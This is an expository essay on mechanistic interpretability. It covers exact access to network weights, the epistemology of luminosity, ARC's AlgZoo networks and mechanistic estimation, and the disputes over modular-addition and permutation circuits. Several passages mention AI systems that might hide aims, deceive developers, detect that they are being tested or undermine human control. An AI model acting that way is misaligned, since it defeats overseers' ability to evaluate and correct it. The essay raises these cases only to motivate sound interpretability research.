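# Exact access to an AI system's weights and activations, and knowledge of what they compute

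## What can be read exactly, and what it would be to know what it computes

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a training procedure sets. Such networks can recognise images and play board games, and very large ones called language models write chatbots' answers. Developers can read every weight, and every intermediate value the program calculates, without measurement error, but may still be unable to explain how the network reaches its answers or tell whether it pursues an aim that nobody intended. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to provide this understanding by finding the algorithm inside the network. The difference between reading a network's values and understanding what it computes is also relevant to an old question in the theory of knowledge,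 which is whether there are any facts, even about one's own mind, that one can always detect by looking.

### Layers, weights and activations

A network takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list. An image goes in as the brightness of its pixels, and a text as numbers that stand for its words or pieces of words. Layers of simple units called neurons connect the input to the output. Each neuron multiplies the numbers that reach it by its own weights, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function to the sum. This function is often ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which passes to the next layer. If x is the list of numbers entering a layer and W is the table of its weights, the layer's activations are h = ReLU(Wx).

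Without ReLU or a similar nonlinear function, any stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum. ReLU's kink at zero lets a network treat some inputs differently from others.

The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. Training starts with random weights, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Programmers write this training procedure, but not the steps the trained network uses to distinguish a cat from a dog.

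### Why the reading is exact

Since the weights are digital, a developer can copy them perfectly, stop a computation after any layer, record the activations, change one of them and resume the computation. No neuroscientist can do this to a brain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe observations of networks as "exactly precise" and experiments on them as "perfectly reproducible".

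A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, partly because the software usually picks each next word at random from among the likely ones. Some variation remains even with the random choice switched off, because computers keep only so many digits and rounding can make the result of a sum depend on its order. In an example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Running the same matrix multiplication twice still gives results identical to the last bit. According to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), the remaining variation in an online service comes mainly from changes in the number of requests the server handles together, which depends on demand and alters how the machine carries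 out the sums.

The company published code that removes the effect, so developers can make runs repeatable if they accept some loss of speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports fully repeatable runs built on that work, with a performance overhead of about 34 per cent. It also reports that two independent training runs of the language model Qwen3-8B produced identical curves.

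### A network with nine weights

Suppose a network receives two numbers, a and b, and has three neurons in its middle layer. The first computes ReLU(a − b), the second ReLU(b) and the third ReLU(−b). The output adds the first two activations and subtracts the third. There are nine weights in all, each of them 1, −1 or 0. The second and third neurons are there only to carry b through a layer that would otherwise wipe out negative values, since ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b) is always just b. The whole network therefore computes

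ReLU(a − b) + b.

Here is what it does with four pairs of numbers.

| a | b | a − b | ReLU(a − b) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | −4 | 0 | 7 |
| −2 | −5 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

As written, the formula subtracts b from a, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and adds b back. The last column is the larger of the two inputs in every row, and a short proof shows that the network computes max(a, b) for any inputs. If a is greater than b, the first term is a − b, and adding b gives a. Otherwise, the first term is zero and the output is b.

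A person could have all nine weights and calculate any output correctly without noticing that the network returns the larger of its two inputs. Someone who knows this can see at once that swapping the inputs changes nothing and that the output is never below either input. The first person could work out both facts, but only after thinking to ask about them. The identity behind this network also appears in networks that nobody designed. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, which presents a collection of very small trained networks as test cases, uses it to work out what single neurons hold.

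### From the numbers to the goals

"Knowing what a network computes" covers several kinds of knowledge, and the little network can separate most of them.

Knowing the numbers means knowing the weights and, for a given input, the activations. Quite different numbers can produce the same outputs. For example, doubling the two weights going into the first neuron and halving the weight coming out of it leaves the output unchanged for every input.

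The function a network computes is the complete pairing of inputs with outputs. Anyone who has the weights can find any single pair by running the network, but establishing a claim about all the pairs is harder. Doing so for max took two lines of algebra. For a language model, the claim "it never gives this kind of answer" covers vastly more texts than anyone could feed it.

The algorithm is the series of steps that leads from input to output, and two networks can compute the same function with different algorithms. Another network might add a and b, add the distance between them, which ReLU can supply as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), and halve the total. For 7 and 3 that gives (10 + 4)/2 = 7. This network also always returns the larger number, so no record of inputs and outputs could show which of the two procedures a network uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place this distinction within a scheme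 from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated what a computation is for, the algorithm and representations that carry it out, and the physical machinery underneath. They argue that we know essentially everything there is to know formally about a neural network's machinery. Researchers lack an account at Marr's other two levels.

Features are the properties that activations represent, such as that a picture contains an ear or that a sentence is in French. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that features are generally not single neurons or weights, and that researchers have to posit them much as physicists posited subatomic particles. They also adopt three tests for whether a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. The first neuron of the max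 network passes all three for the property "a is greater than b". It is positive exactly when a is greater, and forcing it to zero makes the network output b even when a is greater. The neuron can also be wrong. If someone feeds in a = 3 and b = 7 but sets the neuron to 4 by hand, the network outputs 11, as it would if a were four more than b.

The weights don't determine what a and b represent. They could be bids in an auction, with the winning bid as the output, or thermometer readings, with the warmer one as the output. The nine numbers are the same in both cases, so only the network's surroundings could determine which case applies.

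Goals and beliefs are even further from what can be read directly. Saying that a system has a goal is a claim about what it would do in many situations, most of which have never come up. Such states matter most in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers want to know whether a system wants something its developers do not, whether it means to deceive them, and whether it has worked out that it is being tested. The max network has no goals or beliefs. For systems that might have them, no one has a way to derive "it is trying to deceive us" from activations as we can derive "max" from nine weights in two lines of algebra.

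### A complete description that nobody understands

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that after training we have all the weights and elementary operations, and so "a complete description of the network and its computations". Yet neither they nor anyone they know feels that they grasp how the processing works. Nobody can explain how a network that plays Go picks one move over another, except by pointing at the weights.

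In Lillicrap and Kording's sense, understanding a system requires a description compact enough for a person to take in and pass on. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody knows a similarly short way to state how good a Go position is. Networks trained to classify photographs are hard to shrink below about 100,000 free parameters, and the smaller networks are no easier to interpret. Lillicrap and Kording think this is to be expected, because most of what such a network learns is specific detail about the world. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and a famous song has red ones. No general principle yields these facts. They recommend studying how networks learn, because the learning rules fit on a few pages.

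Six years later, Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that complete access has not brought understanding, but they are more hopeful about the search for it. They argue that a network that handles examples it has never seen must have learned some regularity, and that regularities make a shorter description possible. A shorter description is not always clearer, they concede, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that let networks handle new examples. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this conjecture is true.

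The two papers disagree less than they appear to. A network can contain both short algorithms and many specific details, and researchers have to study each network to find out how much of its behaviour depends on the algorithms and how much on the details. A developer worried about safety also doesn't need a compact account of everything the network has learned. Knowing one fact might be enough, such as whether the network has a hidden aim, but neither paper shows that this fact has a short description.

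### In a position to know

Philosophers have a vocabulary for facts that a person could know but may not know yet. Much of it comes from Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). Roughly, you are in a position to know something if nothing hides it from you, so that you would know it if you did what you could to settle the question. *Epistemic cans*, by Kearl and Willard-Kyle, shows that this phrase can be read more or less strictly. Albert is at home in a windowless study while it is raining, and he would have to get up to check the weather. He is in a position to know that it is raining on a loose reading, which lets him go and look, but not on a strict one, which lets him only process the evidence he already has. Kearl and Willard-Kyle think that neither reading is privileged and that context decides which one applies.

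The strict reading is natural for someone who already has every number, since they have no more evidence to gather. However, while a person wondering whether they feel cold can process the evidence in a moment, a person with billions of weights might need a calculation that takes longer than a lifetime. It would be odd to say that a fact found only through such a calculation isn't hidden.

A condition is luminous if, whenever it holds, one is in a position to know that it holds (Srinivasan 2013, *Are We Luminous?*). Berker, in *Luminosity Regained*, lists conditions that people find it natural to regard as luminous, among them being in pain, feeling cold and believing something. Having hands is not one of them, because someone blind and paralysed might have hands and be unable to tell. A condition fails to be luminous if there is even one possible case in which it holds and one is not in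 a position to know that it does. The definition does not require that one actually know that the condition holds, or that one can always tell when it is absent. Williamson argues that hardly any condition is luminous, and that even feeling cold is not.

A guise is the way a fact is presented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* discusses the standard example of Lois Lane, who knows one man under two names. She accepts that Superman is strong but denies that Clark Kent is. Philosophers dispute whether she has two thoughts or takes two attitudes to the same thought, but they agree that she could be perfectly rational without realizing that Superman and Clark Kent are the same man. Similarly, the person with the nine weights knows that the output is ReLU(a − b) + b but may not know that this is the larger of a and b.

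Guises also matter to luminosity. Jenkins (2018) notes in *Luminosity in the stream of consciousness* that Williamson allows that a condition which holds in every possible case can be luminous, so long as it appears "in a simple tautological guise". ReLU(a − b) + b equals max(a, b) in every possible case, but whether a reader is in a position to know this depends on how it is presented.

### The developer and the system

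A network's states might be luminous to two different readers. One is the developer, who examines the network from outside with copies of it, measuring tools, other programs, and as much time as the budget allows. Philosophers usually discuss luminosity as a relation between people and their own states, but the idea extends easily enough to the developer. A state of the system is luminous to the developer if, whenever the system is in that state, the developer is in a position to know that it is.

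An AI system computes with its activations, but that does not mean it can read them. When the first neuron of the max network holds a 4, that 4 changes the output, but nothing in the network registers that it is there. A language model ordinarily receives text that does not include its own weights. If someone gave it the weights file and tools to analyse it, it would be in the same position as the developer, with the same billions of numbers to interpret. Experiments are needed to determine whether it also has a more direct route, so that its reports about an internal state depend on that state in the right way.

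Researchers have tried to understand networks ranging from one with ten parameters to large language models that they searched for hidden objectives. In each case they could read the weights and activations, so the question is what they still did not know, and why. They may have lacked computing power or a concept they needed to interpret the numbers. They may also have been looking for something that was not defined precisely enough to be identified from any set of numbers.

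## Three tiny networks that find the second-largest number

The network with ten parameters belongs to AlgZoo, a collection of small trained networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026. ARC's researchers think they understand a network with 32 parameters more or less fully, but they failed to understand one with 432 despite substantial effort. Language models can easily do the tasks these networks were built for, so ARC thinks that fully understanding the small networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models.

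### The task and the equations

Each network receives a list of numbers and has to give the position of the second-largest. For the list 3, 1, 5, 2 the right answer is the first position, which holds the 3. The networks are recurrent, which means that they take in one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step to update a set of activations, the hidden state. The hidden state starts at h₀ = 0. For a list x₀, …, xₙ₋₁ the network then computes

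hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(Wʰʰhₜ + Wʰⁱxₜ) for t = 0, …, n − 1

logits = Wᵒʰhₙ.

The logits are scores, one for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. Wʰⁱ holds the weights from the input to the hidden neurons, Wʰʰ those from the hidden neurons to one another, and Wᵒʰ those from the hidden neurons to the scores. A network with d hidden neurons and n input numbers has d + d² + nd weights.

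| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | all but about 1 in 13,000 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% |

The accuracies are for lists of random numbers from a normal distribution.

### Ten parameters

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. ARC hand-built a network that always finds it and is easier to follow than the trained one. Its input weights are 1 and −1. The rows of Wʰʰ are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the rows of Wᵒʰ are (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

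After the first number, the two neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). At the next step, the first neuron receives −ReLU(x₀) + ReLU(−x₀) + x₁, which equals x₁ − x₀, and the second receives x₀ − x₁. The ReLU keeps whichever of these is positive. The scores are x₁ − x₀ for the first position and x₀ − x₁ for the second, so the smaller number always gets the higher score. For 5 and 2, the scores are −3 and 3, and the network correctly picks the second position.

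The trained network does nearly the same thing with less regular weights. ARC rescaled its neurons to make the input weights exactly 1 and −1, a rescaling that leaves the network's outputs unchanged. After this rescaling, every other weight has the same sign as its counterpart in the hand-built network. In Wʰʰ, the entries that are −1 in the hand-built network are between −1 and 0 in the trained one, and the entries that are 1 in the hand-built network are at least 1 in the trained one.

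Let Δ be the second score minus the first. It should be negative when x₁ is the larger number and positive when x₀ is. Each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it, so if we draw every pair (x₀, x₁) as a point on a plane, the plane divides into regions within which Δ is a plain weighted sum. The network adds no constants, so the boundaries are straight lines running out from the origin. From the signs and sizes of the weights, ARC proved that there are six regions and that in each of them

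Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with a₀ and a₁ both positive.

Four of the regions each lie on one side of the diagonal x₀ = x₁. Comparing a₀ with a₁ is enough to show that the network is always right there. For example, if x₁ > x₀ > 0 and a₁ > a₀, then Δ must be negative. The other two regions straddle the diagonal, and there the network is always right only if a₀ and a₁ are equal. In the trained network they agree to about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹), so the network is wrong only in two thin slivers between the diagonal and the line where Δ is zero.

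The error rate follows from the width of the slivers. A line whose slope differs from 1 by a small amount δ makes an angle of about δ/2 radians with the diagonal, so the two slivers together take up about 1/2,048 of a radian. A pair of normally distributed numbers is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and a full circle is 2π radians, so the network should fail on one pair in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while testing random pairs would take tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. It also shows which steps the network takes and on which inputs they fail.

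### What counts as an explanation

ARC holds that explaining a trained network means producing a "mechanistic estimate" of its performance, such as the 1 in 13,000 above. An estimate is mechanistic if it is deduced from the network's structure. Running the network on random inputs and averaging the results is inductive, because it relies on the untested inputs resembling the tested ones.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which sampling and mechanistic estimation produce different answers. Suppose an estimator has found no structure in a network and so estimates its average output as 0. The network is then run on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and outputs 1 every time. Someone relying on samples would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator has to give 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no structure linking those 100 inputs to the rest.

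This makes more sense for rare disasters. In another example from the same essay, a system does something catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew from the system's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in all.

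ARC grades mechanistic estimates in two ways. One is to compare their squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. The other, surprise accounting, asks how much of a coincidence the network's performance still is once we have the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

Surprise is measured in bits, and noticing something that had one chance in 2ᵏ of being true adds k bits. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applies this to a circuit of logic gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs. With no explanation, the total surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, adds one bit but brings the total down to about 107. The whole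 pattern is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. Noticing this adds 23 bits and leaves no further surprise, because "this or not this" is always true.

Here is the same sum for the network with ten weights.

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons (possible whatever the weights are) | 0 |
| Check the signs of 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 entries of Wʰʰ is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
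| Check which coefficient is larger in each of the 4 side regions | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients agree to one part in 2¹¹ in each of the 2 diagonal regions | 22 |
| Surprise that remains, given all this | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

On this account, a network is fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. ARC thinks 40 bits is plausibly the right amount, since training probably did have to make the coefficients nearly equal. ARC hasn't measured the optimisation separately, so this is a judgement, but with so few weights it's hard to see what the explanation could have missed.

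### Thirty-two parameters

Checking the regions one at a time soon stops working, because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. The surprise of checking them all would far exceed the number of bits in the weights. ARC would not accept such an explanation even for the four-neuron network, which takes only three numbers as input.

Its researchers relied instead on approximate symmetries. The hand-built network for two numbers, whose symmetry is exact, shows how symmetry saves work. Changing the sign of both inputs swaps the activations of the two neurons and reverses both scores, so checking every case in which x₀ is positive also settles those in which it is negative. The symmetries of the 32-parameter network are only approximate. Jacob Hilton of ARC worked out two estimates of its accuracy that use different symmetries and require different amounts of computation.

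The estimates roughly match the efficiency of random sampling. ARC says it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, though it concedes that this is less clear than for the smaller one. The analysis also led to a hand-built network that is right 99.99% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the trained one.

### Four hundred and thirty-two parameters

With 16 neurons and ten numbers, ARC gave up on regions and looked for features in the activations. After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 turned out to form a small circuit that the other neurons barely affect. If we round their weights to whole numbers, each new input x updates them as follows:

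neuron 2 becomes ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄),

where n₂ and n₄ are their values from the step before. The sum of the two is always the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. When a new number beats the old maximum, neuron 4 takes on the difference, and neuron 2 absorbs it one step later. Neurons 6 and 7 draw on this pair. Neuron 6 becomes ReLU(n₂ − x) and neuron 7 becomes ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x). With the list 3, 1, 5, 2 the values are these.

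| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum of 2 and 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

In the last row, neuron 7 holds 3, the gap between the current number, 2, and the maximum, 5. Neuron 6 depends on a maximum that is one step out of date, so it leaves out the number just before the current one, which is the 5. The largest number without it is 3, so neuron 6 holds 1, the gap between 3 and 2. ARC calls this feature a leave-one-out maximum. Neuron 1 holds another, which leaves out the number two places before the current one. Such features suit the task because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the maximum.

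ARC extended the idea into a hand-built network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. It needs 22 neurons, so the trained network, which has 16, can't be a copy of it.

The account stops there for three reasons. The five neurons described so far are easy to interpret because most of their incoming weights are close to zero, but most of the other eleven have dense connections. ARC also could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built version, so it is unclear how far the two use the same method. Finally, the formulas above are approximations whose errors grow as neurons build on one another, and nobody has worked out how large they become. These errors matter because the trained network fails on nearly one list in twenty, and a description of a tidier network that hardly ever fails can't explain those failures.

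### Competing with random sampling

ARC turned the gap into a challenge to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically, with no more squared error than random sampling has for the same amount of computation. To rule out lucky guesses, the test averages the error over many versions of the network with noise added to the weights. ARC would consider success "a major research breakthrough".

Sampling gives an easy estimate of a network's accuracy. One run takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, and a hundred runs on random lists typically give the accuracy to within about two percentage points. Sampling is hard to beat because any reasoning about the weights has to use the same small amount of computation.

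ARC nevertheless conjectures that it is always possible to do as well, for any network whatever. *Competing with sampling* sets out this "matching sampling principle". Let M be a kind of network with weights θ that receives a context c and a random input x. The principle says that there is an estimator for M and, for every θ, an explanation whose length is at most proportional to that of θ. Given the explanation, a context and any tolerance ε, the estimator must meet these conditions:

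- it takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network;
- its squared error, averaged over contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output, which is the error one gets from averaging 1/ε² random runs;
- it is mechanistic.

The context prevents cheating. If there were only one quantity to estimate, the explanation could just contain its value. To help with randomly chosen questions, the explanation must describe the network's structure.

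The argument for the principle is that large deviations have causes. If a crude calculation predicts that a circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49% and chance could not have produced the difference, then something in the circuit caused it, and an explanation can describe that cause. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture came from the same idea. Any deviation without such a cause is effectively random, and the estimator can handle it by checking cases one by one, which does no worse than sampling.

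In 2026 results on networks with random weights gave the principle further support. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from statistics of the input, such as means and correlations, and calculates how each layer transforms them, without running the network on any input. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers of n neurons, the method can be faster than sampling by a factor of n. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was even greater for rare events. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than sampling could detect,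 with an error of less than 30 per cent. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that are competitive with sampling on several random mathematical problems, including counting the solutions of random logical formulas.

None of this applies to the 432-parameter network, which is trained, narrow and recurrent. The methods for random networks assume that activations are nearly normally distributed, and training can make the departures from that distribution important. The methods also break down as networks get deeper. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder, because using the same weights at every step lets more structure arise. ARC researcher Michael Winer writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that, on finding structure and feeding it to an estimator, "we don't have a single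 non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

ARC's researchers have no formal definition of "mechanistic", and they had hoped to replace the word with something measurable. If mechanistic estimators could always beat sampling by at least a small margin, researchers could search for estimators that do so without relying on the word. That hope suffered a setback in December. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they checked with the proof assistant Lean. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires mechanistic estimators only to match sampling. But the principle's third condition still depends on what ARC's researchers are willing to call mechanistic.

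### Whether the standard is too strict

Two readers attempted the challenge in the comments on ARC's post. One found that the activations of four neurons follow a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in those activations. The reader could explain only part of how the weights produce this pattern, and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

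The other reader, Martin Keane, found that setting every input except the two largest to zero raises the accuracy to 100%, which suggests that the other eight numbers cause the mistakes. Keane also described how the network stores a position. The hidden state moves along a spiral at each step, and the output weights convert its angle into a place in the list. A shift about a quarter of the size separates cases in which the largest number came first from those in which the second-largest did.

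That is a lot of structure, and many researchers would call it an explanation. Hilton asked whether Keane could turn it into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which ReLUs are active at each step, which lets several steps be combined into a single linear one, but had posted no estimate by March 2026. In June, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) introduced a contest for random networks and still described the problem for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". Nobody appears to have met the challenge by early December 2026, but few people have published attempts, so this is weak evidence that it can't be done.

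Someone who knows that neurons 2 and 4 hold the running maximum can predict that resetting both to zero halfway through will make the network lose track of the largest number so far. This is knowledge of the algorithm, but it doesn't count under ARC's test until it yields a competitive estimate. Hilton's request can look unreasonable for that reason, but someone can understand a method well and have no idea how often it fails.

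On the other hand, the readers' formulas summarise what the network did on the lists they tried, so they have the same weakness as sampling. A fit of 99.2% doesn't show whether the mistakes come from the remainder. This hardly matters for the accuracy of a toy network, which anyone can measure. It does matter for ARC's ultimate question, which is whether a highly capable system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Hilton and colleagues point out that such a system may not be fooled by the situations its testers set up. If so, a description based on its behaviour in tests would be wrong about the situations that matter.

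The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) standard is also looser than proof. Researchers have proved bounds on the accuracy of small networks that do arithmetic, but a proof has to account for the worst possible interaction between all the parts of a network, which ARC thinks is unworkable for large networks. Researchers making a mechanistic estimate may instead assume that parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

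So the standard is reasonable for deciding whether to trust an account of a network on inputs nobody has tried. It is less convincing as a definition of understanding, partly because it denies credit to Keane. Another problem is that the explanations the Alignment Research Center has in mind are for an algorithm to use, and may be as long as the network's weights and as incomprehensible to a person. Someone could use such an explanation to meet the challenge by calculating the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights, and still be unable to say how the network finds the second-largest number.

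## Small networks with more than one explanation

Nobody has a complete account of the 432-parameter network. For two other families of small networks, researchers published accounts they considered complete, but others who studied the same kinds of network disagreed. Closer study settled some of these disputes. In other cases, several explanations fit a network equally well, and further study may not help.

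### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition is addition that wraps round. On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, so 10 + 5 = 3 (mod 12). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to do this with 113 numbers instead of 12. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

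According to Nanda and colleagues, the network had learned to place numbers on a circle and add their angles:

1. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), and b becomes (cos wb, sin wb). Here w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. The network combines the two points into the point for a + b, using the identities cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
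3. Each possible answer c gets the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the right answer.

With a single frequency, the right answer would score 1, barely above the best wrong answer at cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The network uses five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. Different wrong answers score close to 1 at each frequency, so only the right answer scores high on all five.

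The evidence looked strong. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved it. The formula in step 3 accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing those scores with the formula's values reduced the error. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm".

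### Clock or pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition with 59 numbers and concluded that some of them carry out step 2 differently. They called the method of Nanda and colleagues the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

A Pizza network averages the two points. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and doubling 3 gives the right answer, 6. But 8 and 10 also add up to 6 (mod 12), and their midpoint lies in the direction of 9. Opposite directions therefore stand for the same answer, like opposite slices of a pizza, and the network needs a step that treats them alike, such as taking absolute values.

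The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends on how far apart a and b are. The midpoint between 12 and 6 is the centre of the clock, which gives no direction. A Pizza network therefore gets almost no information from a frequency that puts a and b on opposite sides of the circle, and has to rely on its other frequencies. The distance between a and b makes no difference in a Clock network, and researchers can check for this contrast in the activations.

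Attention is the part of a transformer that sets how strongly each piece of the input affects the others. Zhong and colleagues found the Clock in networks with trainable attention and the Pizza in networks whose attention they had fixed in advance. As they varied the strength of the attention and the width of the network, networks switched abruptly from one method to the other. Some ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel. The same training data could apparently produce different algorithms, so an explanation of one network might not carry over to the next.

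Two papers from 2025 dispute this. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more abstract method, which they compare to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, for example, only 10 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The moduli 59 and 113 are prime, so they can't be split into smaller divisors this way, but each frequency still picks out a band of candidate answers that lie close together on its circle, and the bands for several frequencies overlap only around the right answer. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in their trained networks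 closely followed a logarithmic curve.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that trained networks use the Clock at all. They grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at the shape that each group's combined activations form over all pairs of inputs, rather than studying neurons one at a time. In the first layer, each neuron adds a wave in the input *a* to a wave in the input *b*. They proved that if the peaks of the two waves line up, the shape must be the filled disc that the Pizza produces. If the peaks are independent, the shape is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and in neither case can it be the Clock's circle.

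They then downloaded a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. It had the disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation. Across 703 trained networks, those with fixed attention were almost indistinguishable from those with trainable attention. Only networks that keep the two inputs separate at the start formed a torus, and the disc is a flattened torus.

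Much of the original explanation still holds, including the circles, the frequencies and the adding up of scores. Step 2 is in dispute, and the 2023 tests were a weak check on it because removing a frequency disables both a Clock and a Pizza, and both methods eventually produce waves in a + b. Nanda and colleagues had every weight and a formula that nearly reproduced the scores, but they still seem to have been wrong about how the network computes them.

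### Multiplying permutations

A permutation is a reordering. Five objects have 120 permutations, and doing one after another always gives one of the 120, so their multiplication table has 14,400 entries. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to fill in tables of this kind, and explained them by generalising the clock face. Their explanation uses representations. A representation replaces each permutation with a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for two permutations a and b, multiplies them, and compares the result with each candidate answer c.

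The comparison uses the trace, which is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For the simplest matrices, which rearrange five objects, the trace is the number of objects that stay in place. If we apply ab and then undo c, all five objects return to where they began only if c = ab, so the right answer has the highest trace.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) reproduced the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. The only matrix multiplication they could find was the simplest kind, which multiplies single numbers that record whether a permutation is odd or even. They found that nearly every neuron sorts permutations into cosets, which are sets such as "all the permutations that move object 1 to place 5".

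A neuron can detect whether two permutations, applied in turn, move object 1 to place 5. The first permutation moves object 1 to some intermediate place, and the second must then move whatever is in that place to place 5. The neuron adds two numbers, one from each permutation. The first number is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending only on where the first permutation puts object 1. The second number depends only on which place's object the second permutation moves to place 5, and each place has the same value as before with its sign reversed. The two numbers cancel exactly when the places match. There are 25 facts of the form "object i goes to place j", and together they identify any permutation of five objects.

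Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one of the two numbers reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both left it at 100 per cent. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value made the error smaller. In their account, the network relies on whether the sum is zero, and the absolute value helps because, unlike ReLU, it doesn't turn negative sums into zero as well. They saw no reason to expect this improvement on the matrix account. Even so, they wrote that it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

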